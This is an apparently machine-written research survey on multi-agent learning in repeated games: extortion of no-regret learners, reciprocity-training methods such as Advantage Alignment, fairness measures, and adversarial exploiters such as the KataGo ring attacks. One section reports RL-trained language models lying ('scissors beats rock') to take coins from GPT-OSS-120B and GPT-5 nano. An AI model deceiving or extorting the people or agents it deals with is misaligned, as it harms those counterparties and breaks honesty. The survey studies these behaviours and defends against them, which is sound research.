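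Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to turn any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret. The learner runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each action, and each copy learns what to play instead of that action. The learner then chooses action probabilities that would stay the same if it followed every copy's recommendation.

Ordinary no-regret learning gives the same protection if the learner has only two actions or the game is zero-sum. In general, though, low swap regret is necessary. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) shows that for any learner without it, there is a game in which a manipulator gains more than the Stackelberg value. That game may need many actions, so the learner isn't necessarily exploitable in every game it will actually play.

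### How much the guarantee is worth

Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, calculate the most that a manipulator could earn against any no-regret learner. In the example game, this limit is about 1.05 a round, not far above the 0.9 from the simple two-stage plan. They prove that in any given game, at least one no-regret algorithm lets the manipulator reach the limit, but more familiar algorithms can be harder to exploit. In some games, a manipulator can't beat the Stackelberg value against a mean-based learner, even though the general limit is higher.

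They also found a drawback of low swap regret. A manipulator that doesn't know the learner's payoffs must experiment to find which policy to commit to. In some games, the number of rounds this takes grows exponentially with the number of actions against a mean-based learner, but only polynomially against any learner with no swap regret. By correcting its mistakes quickly, a learner also reveals its best replies sooner. However, Hartline points out that a manipulator's earnings may fall to the Stackelberg value very slowly.

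*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) compares algorithms by their "menus", the sets of long-run outcomes a manipulator can choose from once the learner has committed to an algorithm. All no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu, and every other no-regret algorithm's menu contains it. In some games, another algorithm does at least as well as multiplicative weights against every possible manipulator and much better against at least one. No algorithm improves on no-swap-regret algorithms in this way, but the same is true of infinitely many other algorithms. Some of these offer the manipulator a larger menu, which isn't always bad for the learner, since in certain contract problems both sides gain when the learner is open to manipulation.

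The guarantee weakens when a manipulator faces several learners. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two learners each try to match the manipulator's choice of 0 or 1, and the manipulator wants them to disagree. If it alternates between 0 and 1, it plays both equally often, so the learners choose nearly at random and disagree half the time. If it chooses at random, one number comes up more often by chance, both learners lean toward it, and they disagree less. The manipulator therefore gains by planning its sequence of choices, even though each learner has no swap regret. The proof establishes a gain of only about 0.00001 a round, so the example shows that the theorem fails for groups of learners, but not that the loss is serious.

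Collina and colleagues give learning rules that restore the protection if all the learners follow them. The learners have to compute a Nash equilibrium among themselves each round, and the paper proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast method can avoid computations this hard. But having several learners does not always help the manipulator. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the manipulator gets less than the Stackelberg value.

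### From single moves to whole policies

In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner can keep its external regret low relative to any single fixed move only by defecting nearly all the time, because each time it cooperates, it earns at least 1 point less than it would by defecting if the co-player's moves stayed the same. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) note in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that two such learners end up defecting against each other, while tit-for-tat has high external regret. Two tit-for-tat players who always cooperate each have a regret of 2 per round, because external regret is calculated as if the other player would have kept cooperating with a defector.

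One could instead treat a whole policy, such as tit-for-tat, as a single action, and a whole repeated game as a single round. Deng and colleagues prove their theorems for ordinary games with a finite list of actions, so extending them this way is an inference. It requires a finite list of policies, and each repeated game must start afresh.

If the list includes always defecting, a learner with low external regret will average close to the mutual-defection payoff or better. This is an improvement for learners whose updates others have exploited, such as the language model in the ShapeLLM experiment.

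The limit on the manipulator's gain is much less useful. If the manipulator can commit to any policy, the Stackelberg value of the iterated game is about 4.33 a round, compared with 3 from a fair split. An extortioner's payoff approaches the same value as the extortion factor grows. Low external regret is also enough to enforce this limit, because the payoffs don't allow one player to average more than 4.33 while the other averages at least 1. Low swap regret can't lower the limit, since a manipulator can approach the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner.

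Keeping either kind of regret low therefore does not protect a learner against extortion. Any payoff the learner loses by refusing a fixed extortioner counts as regret, so a low-regret learner has to give in, as the co-player that sought the best reply to M-FOS did. The extortioner gains from committing to its strategy, and a better learner only responds to that commitment more accurately.

Low regret doesn't stop an agent from exploiting others either. An agent that cooperates with a player who always cooperates has a regret of 2 a round, so a no-regret learner whose available strategies include always defecting will eventually exploit that player.

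Learning over policies is also slow. A player who remembers one round and never randomizes has 32 possible policies, including the choice of opening move. With multiplicative weights, the bound on average regret falls to 0.1 only after about 35,000 repeated games, and this assumes that after each game the learner sees what all 32 policies would have earned. In practice, it would see only the result of the policy it used.

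Liu and colleagues propose a different benchmark, Repeated Policy Regret. It compares a player's strategy with the best alternative in hindsight, but lets the other players respond to the changed history. Two tit-for-tat players have low regret by this measure, because defecting would have provoked retaliation. Liu and colleagues prove that no learner can keep this regret low in general. Doing so requires that the players' memories be limited and that the alternative strategy not change too much during the game. The new benchmark makes cooperation easier to justify, but the best strategy in hindsight against a fixed extortioner is still to cooperate on the extortioner's terms.

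### Choosing a learning algorithm as a strategic move

If a committed player can take advantage of a learner, a developer may prefer not to deploy one. Brown and colleagues study this choice as a game in which both sides commit to an algorithm before play begins, and ask when two algorithms with no swap regret form a Nash equilibrium, so that neither side would gain by switching. They find that in almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium (one in which neither player randomizes), at least one side would gain by switching to a Stackelberg commitment.

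A similar problem arises in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Two no-regret learners can earn at most 6 points a round between them, so at least one gets 3 or less. That learner's developer could replace it with a fixed extortioner with an extortion factor of 3 and earn about 3.73 a round once the other learner had learned to always cooperate.

Jesse Clifton and Maxime Riché of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit research group, propose to make such a switch unprofitable. In *Towards cooperation in learning games* (2020), they define a "learning game", in which each developer chooses a learning algorithm to deploy and its payoff is the average reward the algorithm earns. A learning equilibrium is a pair of algorithms such that neither developer would gain by deploying a different one. Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2003. Clifton and Riché add that the equilibrium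 should be good for both sides, as measured by a welfare function the developers agree on, such as the sum of the two payoffs.

Learning tit-for-tat trains one policy to maximize the agreed welfare and another to minimize the other agent's reward. It normally plays the cooperative policy. When it detects that the other agent is not learning to cooperate, it switches to the punishing policy for a limited time and then returns to cooperation. This gives developers a reason not to deploy an extortioner at all, whereas an unbending strategy gives an extortioner a reason to demand less.

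The approach depends heavily on what the agents can observe. An earlier draft, Clifton and Riché's *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, proves that punishment can sustain a learning equilibrium if each agent can verify that the other's policy follows from the agreed algorithm. In practice, this probably requires seeing the other agent's parameters. The proof divides time into blocks, and an agent that departs from the algorithm in one block is punished in the next. Each block must be long enough for an agent to learn an effective punishment and carry it out. The proof also assumes that punishment leaves the other agent worse off than cooperation and that agents can learn both policies quickly enough.

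In Clifton and Riché's experiments, each agent sees the state of the game and both players' moves and rewards, but not the other's policy. After each 20-round episode, it uses a statistical test to infer from the moves whether the other agent is learning cooperatively. The test compares two explanations of the other agent's recent moves. Under the first, the other agent is learning to maximize the sum of both players' rewards, with an unknown amount of random exploration at the start. The second can fit any behavior. If the second fits clearly better, the testing agent punishes the other for one episode. It announces the punishment so that the other agent doesn't mistake it for defection and retaliate.

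In the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, two copies of learning tit-for-tat learned to cooperate. Against a selfish naive learner, the algorithm kept punishing, and both players earned little. Clifton and Riché also built an exploiter that knew exactly how strict the test was. It simulated the test and acted selfishly whenever it expected to get away with it. In the long run it cooperated too, but it did some damage first. Over the first 4,000 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma that pays −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection, the results were:

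| Learning tit-for-tat version | Other agent | Learning tit-for-tat's payoff | Other agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient test | A copy | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Lenient test | Exploiter expecting the lenient test | −1.41 | −0.98 |
| Strict test | A copy | −1.28 | −1.20 |
| Strict test | Exploiter expecting the lenient test | −0.91 | −1.81 |

The standard errors are as large as 0.1, so the exploiter's gain of 0.13 in the second row could be due to chance, but its victim's loss of 0.30 is less likely to be. The strict test greatly reduced the payoff of an exploiter that misjudged it. It also reduced payoffs when two cooperative agents met, probably because they sometimes punished each other by mistake.

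Clifton and Riché did not test the algorithm against an extortioner. Its test should detect one with an extortion factor of 3, because regular defection against a steady cooperator doesn't look like learning to maximize joint reward. If the extortioner never changes, the agent loses as much reward by punishing it as by refusing in any other way. The threat of punishment works only if the other developer knows about it, or can learn about it, before committing.

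The experiments also assume that each agent knows the other's reward function, which Clifton and Riché consider perhaps their most restrictive assumption. An agent that could misreport its reward function might shift the agreed policy in its own favor and still pass the test. The developers must also agree in advance on a welfare function and a family of cooperative algorithms. If they choose different ones, two agents that are both trying to cooperate could each classify the other as a defector and punish it.

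## How can agents be trained to reciprocate instead of extort?

Clifton and Riché's learning tit-for-tat cooperates until it detects a selfish co-player, then punishes that player for a while. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, had already built an agent on this pattern, with two trained policies and a rule for switching between them. They trained the cooperative policy by rewarding two agents for the sum of both payoffs, and the defecting policy by rewarding each agent only for its own payoff.

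The finished agent starts with the cooperative policy and estimates how much the co-player has gained by departing from it. When the gain passes a threshold, the agent plays the defecting policy until it has taken the gain back, then returns to cooperation. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a co-player that defects against a cooperator gains 2, and one round of mutual defection takes 2 away. But one round of punishment would not deter a player that always defects, because it would alternate between 5 and 1 and average 3, the same as it would get by cooperating. The agent would average 0.5. With nine rounds of punishment for each defection, the defector averages 1.4 and the agent 0.9.

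The agent is designed to cooperate with a copy of itself and with a player that always cooperates, because neither makes a gain by defecting that the agent would need to take back. But the developer has to decide in advance what counts as cooperation and how harshly to punish defection. Later methods leave more of this to training by changing which of the agent's actions earn credit.

### Making cooperation worth the co-player's while

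LOLA works out how a co-player's parameters will change in its next update. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, replace that calculation with a simple assumption, that a co-player chooses an action more often the more reward it expects from it:

$$\hat\pi^2(b\mid s)=\frac{\exp Q^2(s,b)}{\sum_{b'}\exp Q^2(s,b')}$$

Here $Q^2(s,b)$ is the total reward the co-player expects after taking action $b$ in state $s$, including rewards from later rounds. If cooperating and defecting promise the same reward, the co-player cooperates half the time. If cooperating promises 1 point more, it cooperates 73% of the time, and with 2 points more, 88%. The agent's later moves affect these expectations, so it can make its co-player more cooperative by returning cooperation. The update becomes

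$$\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1=\mathbb E\left[\sum_t A^1_t\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\left(\log\pi^1(a_t\mid s_t)+\log\hat\pi^2(b_t\mid s_t)\right)\right]$$

$A^1_t$ is the agent's advantage in round $t$, the amount by which that round's moves raise its total reward above what it would expect in that state. The first logarithm gives the ordinary policy gradient. The second logarithm changes the agent's policy so that the co-player will more often repeat moves that helped the agent.

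LOQA's update doesn't rule out extortion, since the agent still maximizes only its own reward and could try to get cooperation while giving as little as possible in return. But LOQA agents train against current and earlier versions of themselves, and those co-players use the same method to get the agent to cooperate.

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned a policy close to tit-for-tat. Its probabilities of cooperating did not reach 0 or 1, partly because training eventually consisted almost entirely of mutual cooperation. The agents then had little practice at retaliating and became less likely to do it.

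In the Coin Game on a 3 × 3 grid, two LOQA agents scored about 0.3 on average, while two players that always cooperate scored 0.35. Against a player that always defects, a LOQA agent averaged −0.05, so it lost little. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) later found in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* that LOQA behaved much like their own method in this game, and that their method cooperated with a player that always cooperates.

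LOQA also worked on larger grids, where taking or leaving a coin requires more steps. Aghajohari and colleagues trained three agents per grid size and set a demanding standard for their payoffs. Every LOQA agent met the standard on grids up to 6 × 6, and one fell short on the 7 × 7 grid. M-FOS and POLA, a refinement of LOLA, did not meet it on any grid larger than 3 × 3.

That standard requires a minimum payoff against a copy of the agent and another against a player that always defects. It separates reciprocators from players that always cooperate or always defect. However, an agent that cooperates with its copy but exploits unconditional cooperators would also pass, so the results on larger grids are evidence that agents protect themselves from defectors, but not that they refrain from exploiting cooperators.

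### Training against the best reply

A method that anticipates only a few of its co-player's learning steps may produce an agent that a co-player can exploit by learning for longer. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) found this weakness in POLA agents. It approximated the best reply to them with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations of the game before each move. In the Coin Game, a player using this search earned more against POLA agents than it would have earned from full cooperation.

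Their alternative trains the agent against a "detective", a neural network that learns to find the best reply to whatever policy it faces. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The detective plays an earlier version of the agent, with random noise added to its parameters, and learns to increase its own reward.
2. To judge which policy it faces, the detective simulates taking each available action and then moving at random. The resulting payoffs show how the agent would respond.
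3. The agent plays the detective and updates its policy. The update includes the effect of the agent's policy on the detective's choices, so the agent gets credit for giving the detective a reason to cooperate.
4. The agent plays a copy of itself and learns from both sides' moves. In symmetric games such as the prisoner's dilemma, this is equivalent to sharing the reward between the two copies.

The third step on its own is the leader-follower problem from Press and Dyson's work, and its solution is extortion. M-FOS learned an extortion-like policy when it faced a co-player that sought the best reply. Aghajohari and colleagues note that agents trained against rational opponents learn to count on leniency, exploit it to some extent, and may fail to cooperate with themselves. They added the fourth step for this reason.

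Payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma give a rough estimate of how much weight the fourth step needs. An extortioner with a factor of 3 earns 3.73 against a best reply and 1 against a copy of itself, while tit-for-tat earns 3 against both. If the training objective is a weighted average of the two payoffs, tit-for-tat scores higher once self-play has more than about 27% of the weight. The best-reply step teaches the agent to retaliate, and the shared reward makes a fair split attractive.

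In the Coin Game, tree search cooperated fully with the finished agents, so they gave it no profitable way to defect, whereas the POLA agents did. This is strong evidence that the finished agents protect themselves, but neither the test nor the training covers a player that cooperates unconditionally. The agent trains against the detective, which changes its behavior when treated badly, and against a copy of itself, which can retaliate, so it never has to learn not to exploit a player that does neither.

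### Advantage Alignment, term by term

Duque and colleagues start from LOQA's assumption about the co-player and simplify the update. What remains is an ordinary policy gradient with a different measure of how good each action was:

$$A^*_t=A^1_t+\beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\right)A^2_t$$

- $A^1_t$ is the agent's own advantage in the current round. A naive learner uses only this term.
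- The sum in parentheses adds up the agent's advantages in earlier rounds. It is positive if the game has recently gone better than expected for the agent, and negative if it has gone worse.
- $A^2_t$ is the co-player's advantage in the current round, which is positive if the current moves help the co-player.
- γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which gives recent rounds more weight.
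- β (beta) sets the strength of the whole second term, and 0 gives back the naive learner.

The past and the present appear as a product because helping the co-player now rewards whatever it did before. The agent should therefore help if the co-player's earlier moves were good for the agent, but not if they were bad, since helping encourages more of the same.

For example, in the second round of a prisoner's dilemma, two untrained players who each cooperate half the time expect an average of 2.25 each per round. If the agent cooperates, it gets 3 or 0, an average of 1.5, so its advantage is −0.75. The co-player then gets 3 or 5, an average of 4, so its advantage is 1.75. In this example, β is 1 and γ is 0.9.

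If both players cooperated in the first round, the agent got 3 then, an advantage of 0.75. The credit for cooperating now is

$$-0.75+1\times0.9\times(0.9\times0.75)\times1.75=0.31$$

This is positive, so the agent becomes more likely to cooperate after mutual cooperation. A naive learner would have used only the −0.75 and become less likely to do so. The other first-round outcomes work the same way:

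| First round (agent, co-player) | Agent's advantage in that round | Alignment term for cooperating now | Total credit for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.75 | 1.06 | 0.31 |
| CD | −2.25 | −3.19 | −3.94 |
| DC | 2.75 | 3.90 | 3.15 |
| DD | −1.25 | −1.77 | −2.52 |

The agent learns tit-for-tat, cooperating if the co-player has just cooperated and defecting if the co-player has just defected. Training pushes the agent toward this behavior most weakly after mutual cooperation. In this example, the agent would learn to defect in that case if β were below about 0.7.

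Duque and colleagues name the four combinations of signs. After a good past, the term favors helping the co-player ("cooperative") and discourages harming it ("empathetic"). After a bad past, it discourages helping ("vengeful") and favors harming ("spiteful"). They prove that LOLA and LOQA contain similar products of advantages, though the proof for LOLA requires a restrictive assumption about the policy's parameters.

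Another of their theorems shows that Advantage Alignment leaves two policies unchanged if they form a Nash equilibrium, because every action the players actually take then has an advantage of zero. This preserves bad equilibria as well as good ones, so two agents that always defect would get no signal to stop.

With more than two players, the sum of all the other players' current advantages replaces $A^2_t$. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) also gives this version. The formula adds up the agent's past advantages without recording who caused them, so after one player harms the agent, the agent also gets credit for actions that harm the others.

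### What Advantage Alignment agents do

In 16-round prisoner's dilemmas, the trained agents played much like tit-for-tat across ten training runs. In the Coin Game, they cooperated with copies of themselves and with a player that always cooperates, and a player that always defects could not exploit them. Khan and colleagues' agent Shaper, by contrast, defects once it finds that its co-player cooperates no matter what.

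Duque and colleagues also tested a negotiation game in which two players divide items that they value differently. Both do best over time if each item goes to whoever values it more. Naive learners bid high for everything. Naive learners that shared their rewards cooperated with each other but kept cooperating when selfish agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and did not let a greedy bidder exploit them. Training was unstable, so the researchers selected the version of the agent with the highest payoff instead of the final one.

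Their largest test was Commons Harvest, in which seven players gather apples from six bushes. Apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby, so a group that picks too many destroys its food supply. Five copies of the trained agent shared the bushes with two exploiters. On a scale where a random player scores 0 and an agent trained to exploit scores 1, the copies averaged 1.63 each, and the best alternative method averaged 0.94. These figures are for the best of ten training runs.

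The weight β largely determined how the agents behaved in that game:

| β | Typical behavior | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Eat apples as fast as possible | Greedy |
| 1 | Guard one bush, eat with moderate restraint and zap anyone who approaches | Best score with exploiters present |
| 2 | Rotate among the bushes and leave some apples on each | Best for the group, but easy for greedy players to exploit |

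The best-protected agents, which were neither the greediest nor the kindest, defended a territory and zapped any player who came near, whether or not that player had taken too much.

### Teaching language models to reciprocate

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment to language models in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. Their main model was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which they trained eight times in each of three games. They estimated advantages by running several complete games with the same random events and comparing each game's result with the average of the others. In half of the training games, the model's opponent was an earlier version of itself.

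Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the models played two bargaining games of ten rounds each. In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both can see all the values. They simultaneously propose how many of each to take, and if together they ask for more than there is, the game divides the items in proportion to their requests.

In Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Before making their proposals, the players send each other one message, and they can lie. If both always ask for all ten coins, each gets five, which are worth 50 with the winning hand and 5 with the losing hand, for an average of 27.5. If the player with the losing hand always leaves all the coins to the other, each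 averages 50 over many rounds.

The table gives each player's average payoff per round, in the order the players are named in the pairing. In Split No-Comm, the cooperative and greedy players follow fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, they are models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with shared rewards for the cooperative ones.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy players | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
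| Two Advantage Alignment models | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment model and cooperative player | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment model and greedy player | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Cooperative player and greedy player | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |

The trained models protected themselves well. Against a greedy player, they scored 0.5 points lower in one game and 1.3 lower in the other than greedy players score against each other, and much of that gap may come from cooperating at the start.

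The trained models showed less restraint in Split No-Comm than they had in the prisoner's dilemma. Both players can get at most about 128 each in this game. Against the cooperative player, the trained models got about 6 more than that, while the cooperative player got 25 less. The split resembles mild extortion, because the cooperative player still did better than two greedy players would against each other.

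Part of the inequality comes from failed training, since two of the eight runs in each bargaining game ended in greedy play. If those two runs treated the cooperative player as a greedy player would, the agents from the other six split equally with it in Trust-and-Split, averaging about 43 each, but still came out ahead in Split No-Comm, averaging about 131 to the cooperative player's 114. A developer who deploys a single model therefore has to check how that particular model treats cooperators.

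Piche and colleagues also trained new models to earn as much as possible against frozen opponents in Trust-and-Split. After about 50 training steps, one learner began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model using little reasoning. The learner sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and gave up its coins. Another learner exploited GPT-5 nano in the same way, although the researchers ran that experiment only once.

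Against frozen Advantage Alignment models, a new learner found no way to profit from greed and learned to cooperate. The comparison with GPT-OSS-120B favors these models because they had trained on the game and it had not. But the experiment shows that they stay protected against an opponent that keeps adapting to them. Comparing the two players' payoffs once the learner has stopped improving would also test for extortion.

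Removing the alignment term made the models greedy in all three games. Removing earlier versions of the models as opponents lowered the average payoff between copies in Split No-Comm from 111.4 to 82.7, the level of greedy play. (The 111.4 differs slightly from the table's figure because these tests used only three runs.) When the method no longer compared games that shared the same random events, the models did not learn to cooperate in Trust-and-Split.

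Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce reliable cooperation in the bargaining games, even though the prompts specified which proposals counted as cooperating and which as defecting. But training does not transfer easily to other models. With the same settings, all three runs with Olmo3 7B Instruct failed in Trust-and-Split, and the model's output became malformed. Training is also sensitive to the choice of β. If β is too high, a model can increase the alignment term by doing badly itself while harming its co-player, because the product of two negative advantages is positive.

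### Learning to enforce equal payoffs

These methods all produce fairness at most as a side effect, but an agent can instead make an equal split its goal. *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) extends zero-determinant strategies to games whose state changes, and gives an algorithm that lets an agent learn such a strategy from experience, without coordinating with its opponent.

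Tit-for-tat enforces equal scores when the game never changes. If it falls 5 points behind, it defects until the co-player cooperates and gives those points back, so the scores are never more than 5 points apart.

A changing state makes this harder. In an example based on the Coin Game, a blue player and a red player compete for one coin a round, and the coin's color alternates. A player gets $b$ for any coin, and the other loses $c$ if the coin was its color. If both try to take it, chance decides. Cooperating means taking only coins of one's own color. With $b=1$ and $c=2$, the average payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma:

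| | Player's average payoff | Other player's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Player cooperates, other defects | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Player defects, other cooperates | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |

Even when both players cooperate, their payoffs in a single round are unequal. The blue player gets 1 and the red player 0 in a blue round, and the reverse in a red round. An agent that retaliated every time it fell behind would therefore punish a fair partner. A reciprocating agent has to balance the payoffs over time and take the state into account.

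McAvoy and colleagues define learning more broadly than maximizing payoff. Their agent, the "enforcer", looks for a strategy that keeps the two players' long-run payoffs in a chosen linear relation, exactly or approximately. If the enforcer keeps the payoffs equal, the co-player can raise its own payoff only by raising the enforcer's by the same amount. A generous strategy would let a persistent defector earn more than the enforcer, and an equalizer, which fixes the co-player's payoff, would give the co-player no reason to cooperate.

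Whether a selfish learner cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma depends on its opponent's strategy. In one example, mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets −2. The learner ends up defecting against most fixed strategies, but it quickly learns to cooperate against tit-for-tat. It also learns to cooperate against win-stay, lose-shift, but more slowly, and its opponent's payoff can fall during learning.

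An agent that enforces equal payoffs can't take advantage of a player that always cooperates, and a player that always defects can't earn more than it does. But two such agents could both keep defecting and still have equal payoffs, so the agent also needs to be willing to start cooperating.

### What the agent must know about its co-player

LOLA needs the co-player's parameters, or an estimate of them, and COALA-PG needs the developer to know which training partners are naive learners. The methods above need neither, but each requires other information:

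| Method | Needed during training | Needed during play |
|---|---|---|
| Switching between two policies | Both players' rewards | The co-player's behavior and an estimate of what it gained |
| LOQA | The co-player's rewards and the reward it expects from each action, or an estimate | The agent's ordinary observations |
| Best Response Shaping | Both players' rewards and many simulated games | The agent's ordinary observations |
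| Advantage Alignment | The co-player's advantage in every round | The agent's ordinary observations |
| Enforcing equal payoffs | Both players' rewards | The state and the previous moves |

All of these methods use the co-player's rewards during training. When an agent trains with copies of itself, the developer already has this information. The agent may lack it when it meets a stranger, and a policy that learned to retaliate against harm in training may then misjudge what harms or helps the other player. Duque and colleagues made the item values in their negotiation game public because their method would otherwise have had an unfair advantage over naive learners. In Trust-and-Split, the training algorithm has access to both players' rewards, but the trained model has to infer its co-player's values from the conversation.

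### What does an equal split mean?

An agent that knows its co-player's rewards still can't meaningfully compare them with its own if the two are in different units. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by 3 can change whether they equal the other player's, even though it doesn't affect what that player prefers or which replies are best for it.

The extortion factor has the same problem. Suppose an extortioner enforces a factor of 3, and the co-player's payoffs are then written in units a third as large. The numbers for the co-player's gains triple, so the factor becomes 1, an equal split, even though neither player has changed strategy. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, the symmetry of the payoff table suggests that a point is worth the same to both players, but their behavior cannot confirm this assumption.

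The coins from Trust-and-Split show how far apart different ideas of fairness can be. Suppose that the roles never change, so that one player always values a coin at 10 and the other always values it at 1:

| Rule for dividing ten coins | Coins for the player who values them at 10 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total payoff | 10 | 100, 0 |
| Equal numbers of coins | 5 | 50, 5 |
| Largest product of the payoffs | 5 | 50, 5 |
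| Equal payoffs | 0.9 | 9.1, 9.1 |

Equalizing the players' payoffs gives almost all the coins to the player who values them least. If that player's payoffs were multiplied by ten, the same rule would give each player five coins. Choosing the split with the largest product of payoffs, a rule from John Nash's theory of bargaining, gives each player five coins in either case, because rescaling one player's payoffs multiplies every possible product by the same number. The result still depends on what each player gets if they fail to agree, which is assumed here to be nothing.

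The units used for payoffs also affect training. In Advantage Alignment, dividing the co-player's payoffs by ten has the same effect on the agent as dividing β by ten. In the worked example, either change would have led the agent to learn to defect after mutual cooperation. Rewarding agents for the sum of their payoffs, as in the first of Lerer and Peysakhovich's policies, likewise favors whichever player's payoffs are larger numbers.

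McAvoy and colleagues avoid the difficulty by studying "exchangeable" games, in which players may have different roles at any moment but no lasting differences in position. The blue and red players qualify because each gets its own color equally often. The researchers treat equal payoffs in these games as a proxy for fairness. They say autonomous vehicles from different manufacturers might not qualify. Two companies negotiating a contract, or a person and a company's sales agent, probably wouldn't either.

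Even when players' payoffs have no common unit, one can compare a player's payoff with what the same player would get in other circumstances. A co-player has lost out if it gets less than it could have secured alone. An unconditional cooperator has also lost out if it gets less from an agent than it would from another cooperator. In Split No-Comm, the cooperative player got 102.7 with the Advantage Alignment models but could have got about 128 with an equally cooperative partner.

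## Does training against exploiters make an agent safe, and how is that tested?

Piche and colleagues tested their frozen language models by training new learners to take as much as possible from them. A developer can also use such exploiters during training, so that the agent learns to withstand each one. Researchers have used this adversarial training mostly in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and even there new attackers beat the trained agents. In games where both players can gain, an agent trained this way can also learn to defect against everyone.

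### The exploiter loop

The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Freeze the agent, so that its policy stops changing.
2. Train an exploiter against it, rewarding the exploiter only for its own payoff.
3. Add the exploiter to the agent's pool of training opponents.
4. Retrain the agent against the whole pool, then start again.

Earlier exploiters need to stay in the training pool. Suppose an agent plays only rock in rock-paper-scissors, so the exploiter learns to play paper. If the agent then trains against that exploiter alone, it switches to scissors. The next exploiter plays rock, the agent switches to paper, and the cycle never ends.

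Policy-space response oracles, a method Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, can avoid this cycle. It keeps every policy trained so far, calculates a good mixture of them, and trains a new best reply to that mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, the best reply to rock is paper. The best mixture of rock and paper is to play paper every time, so the next reply is scissors. Once the method has all three policies, the best mixture plays each a third of the time. No reply averages more than 0 against that mixture, so the process can stop.

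DeepMind used a larger version of the loop for AlphaStar, its 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar's main agents trained in a "league" against each other and against frozen earlier players. Some exploiters trained only against the main agents to find their current weaknesses, while others trained against the whole league to find weaknesses that many players shared.

In a zero-sum game, each player can guarantee itself a certain average payoff, called its minimax value, whatever the opponent does. An agent's exploitability is how far above the opponent's minimax value the opponent can get by playing the best reply. The goal of training against exploiters is to reduce this to zero, so that even an opponent that knows the agent's policy can't average more than its minimax value. A trained exploiter gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better exploiter might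 win more.

### New attacks on defended Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found ways to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, by training an adversary against a frozen copy of it. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Go should be a favorable case for adversarial training, because the best programs play far better than any human and an attacker can only make legal moves.

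Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, then ended the game while ahead under the scoring rules. They patched this weakness by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result, then trained a second adversary against the patched program.

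The second adversary won 95.7% of its games, even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions before each move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured it. Both adversaries lose to human amateurs, so they win by exploiting specific weaknesses in KataGo rather than by playing well.

KataGo's developer then added ring positions to the program's regular training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked the resulting versions and tried two further defenses. The first was nine rounds of the exploiter loop. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer,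 which can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

| Defended program | Attack | Positions searched per move by the program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, also trained on both attacks above | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
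| KataGo after nine rounds of the loop | The loop's own last adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the loop | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | New ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The training loop taught KataGo to beat the adversaries it had trained against. With a search of 256 positions, each new version soon won more than 95% of its games against the previous adversary. The loop also made some attacks require more computing power. The separately trained adversary won only 4% of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions. But the loop's last adversary still won 42% of its games against a much deeper search. Training that adversary took about a quarter of the computing power used to train the defended KataGo.

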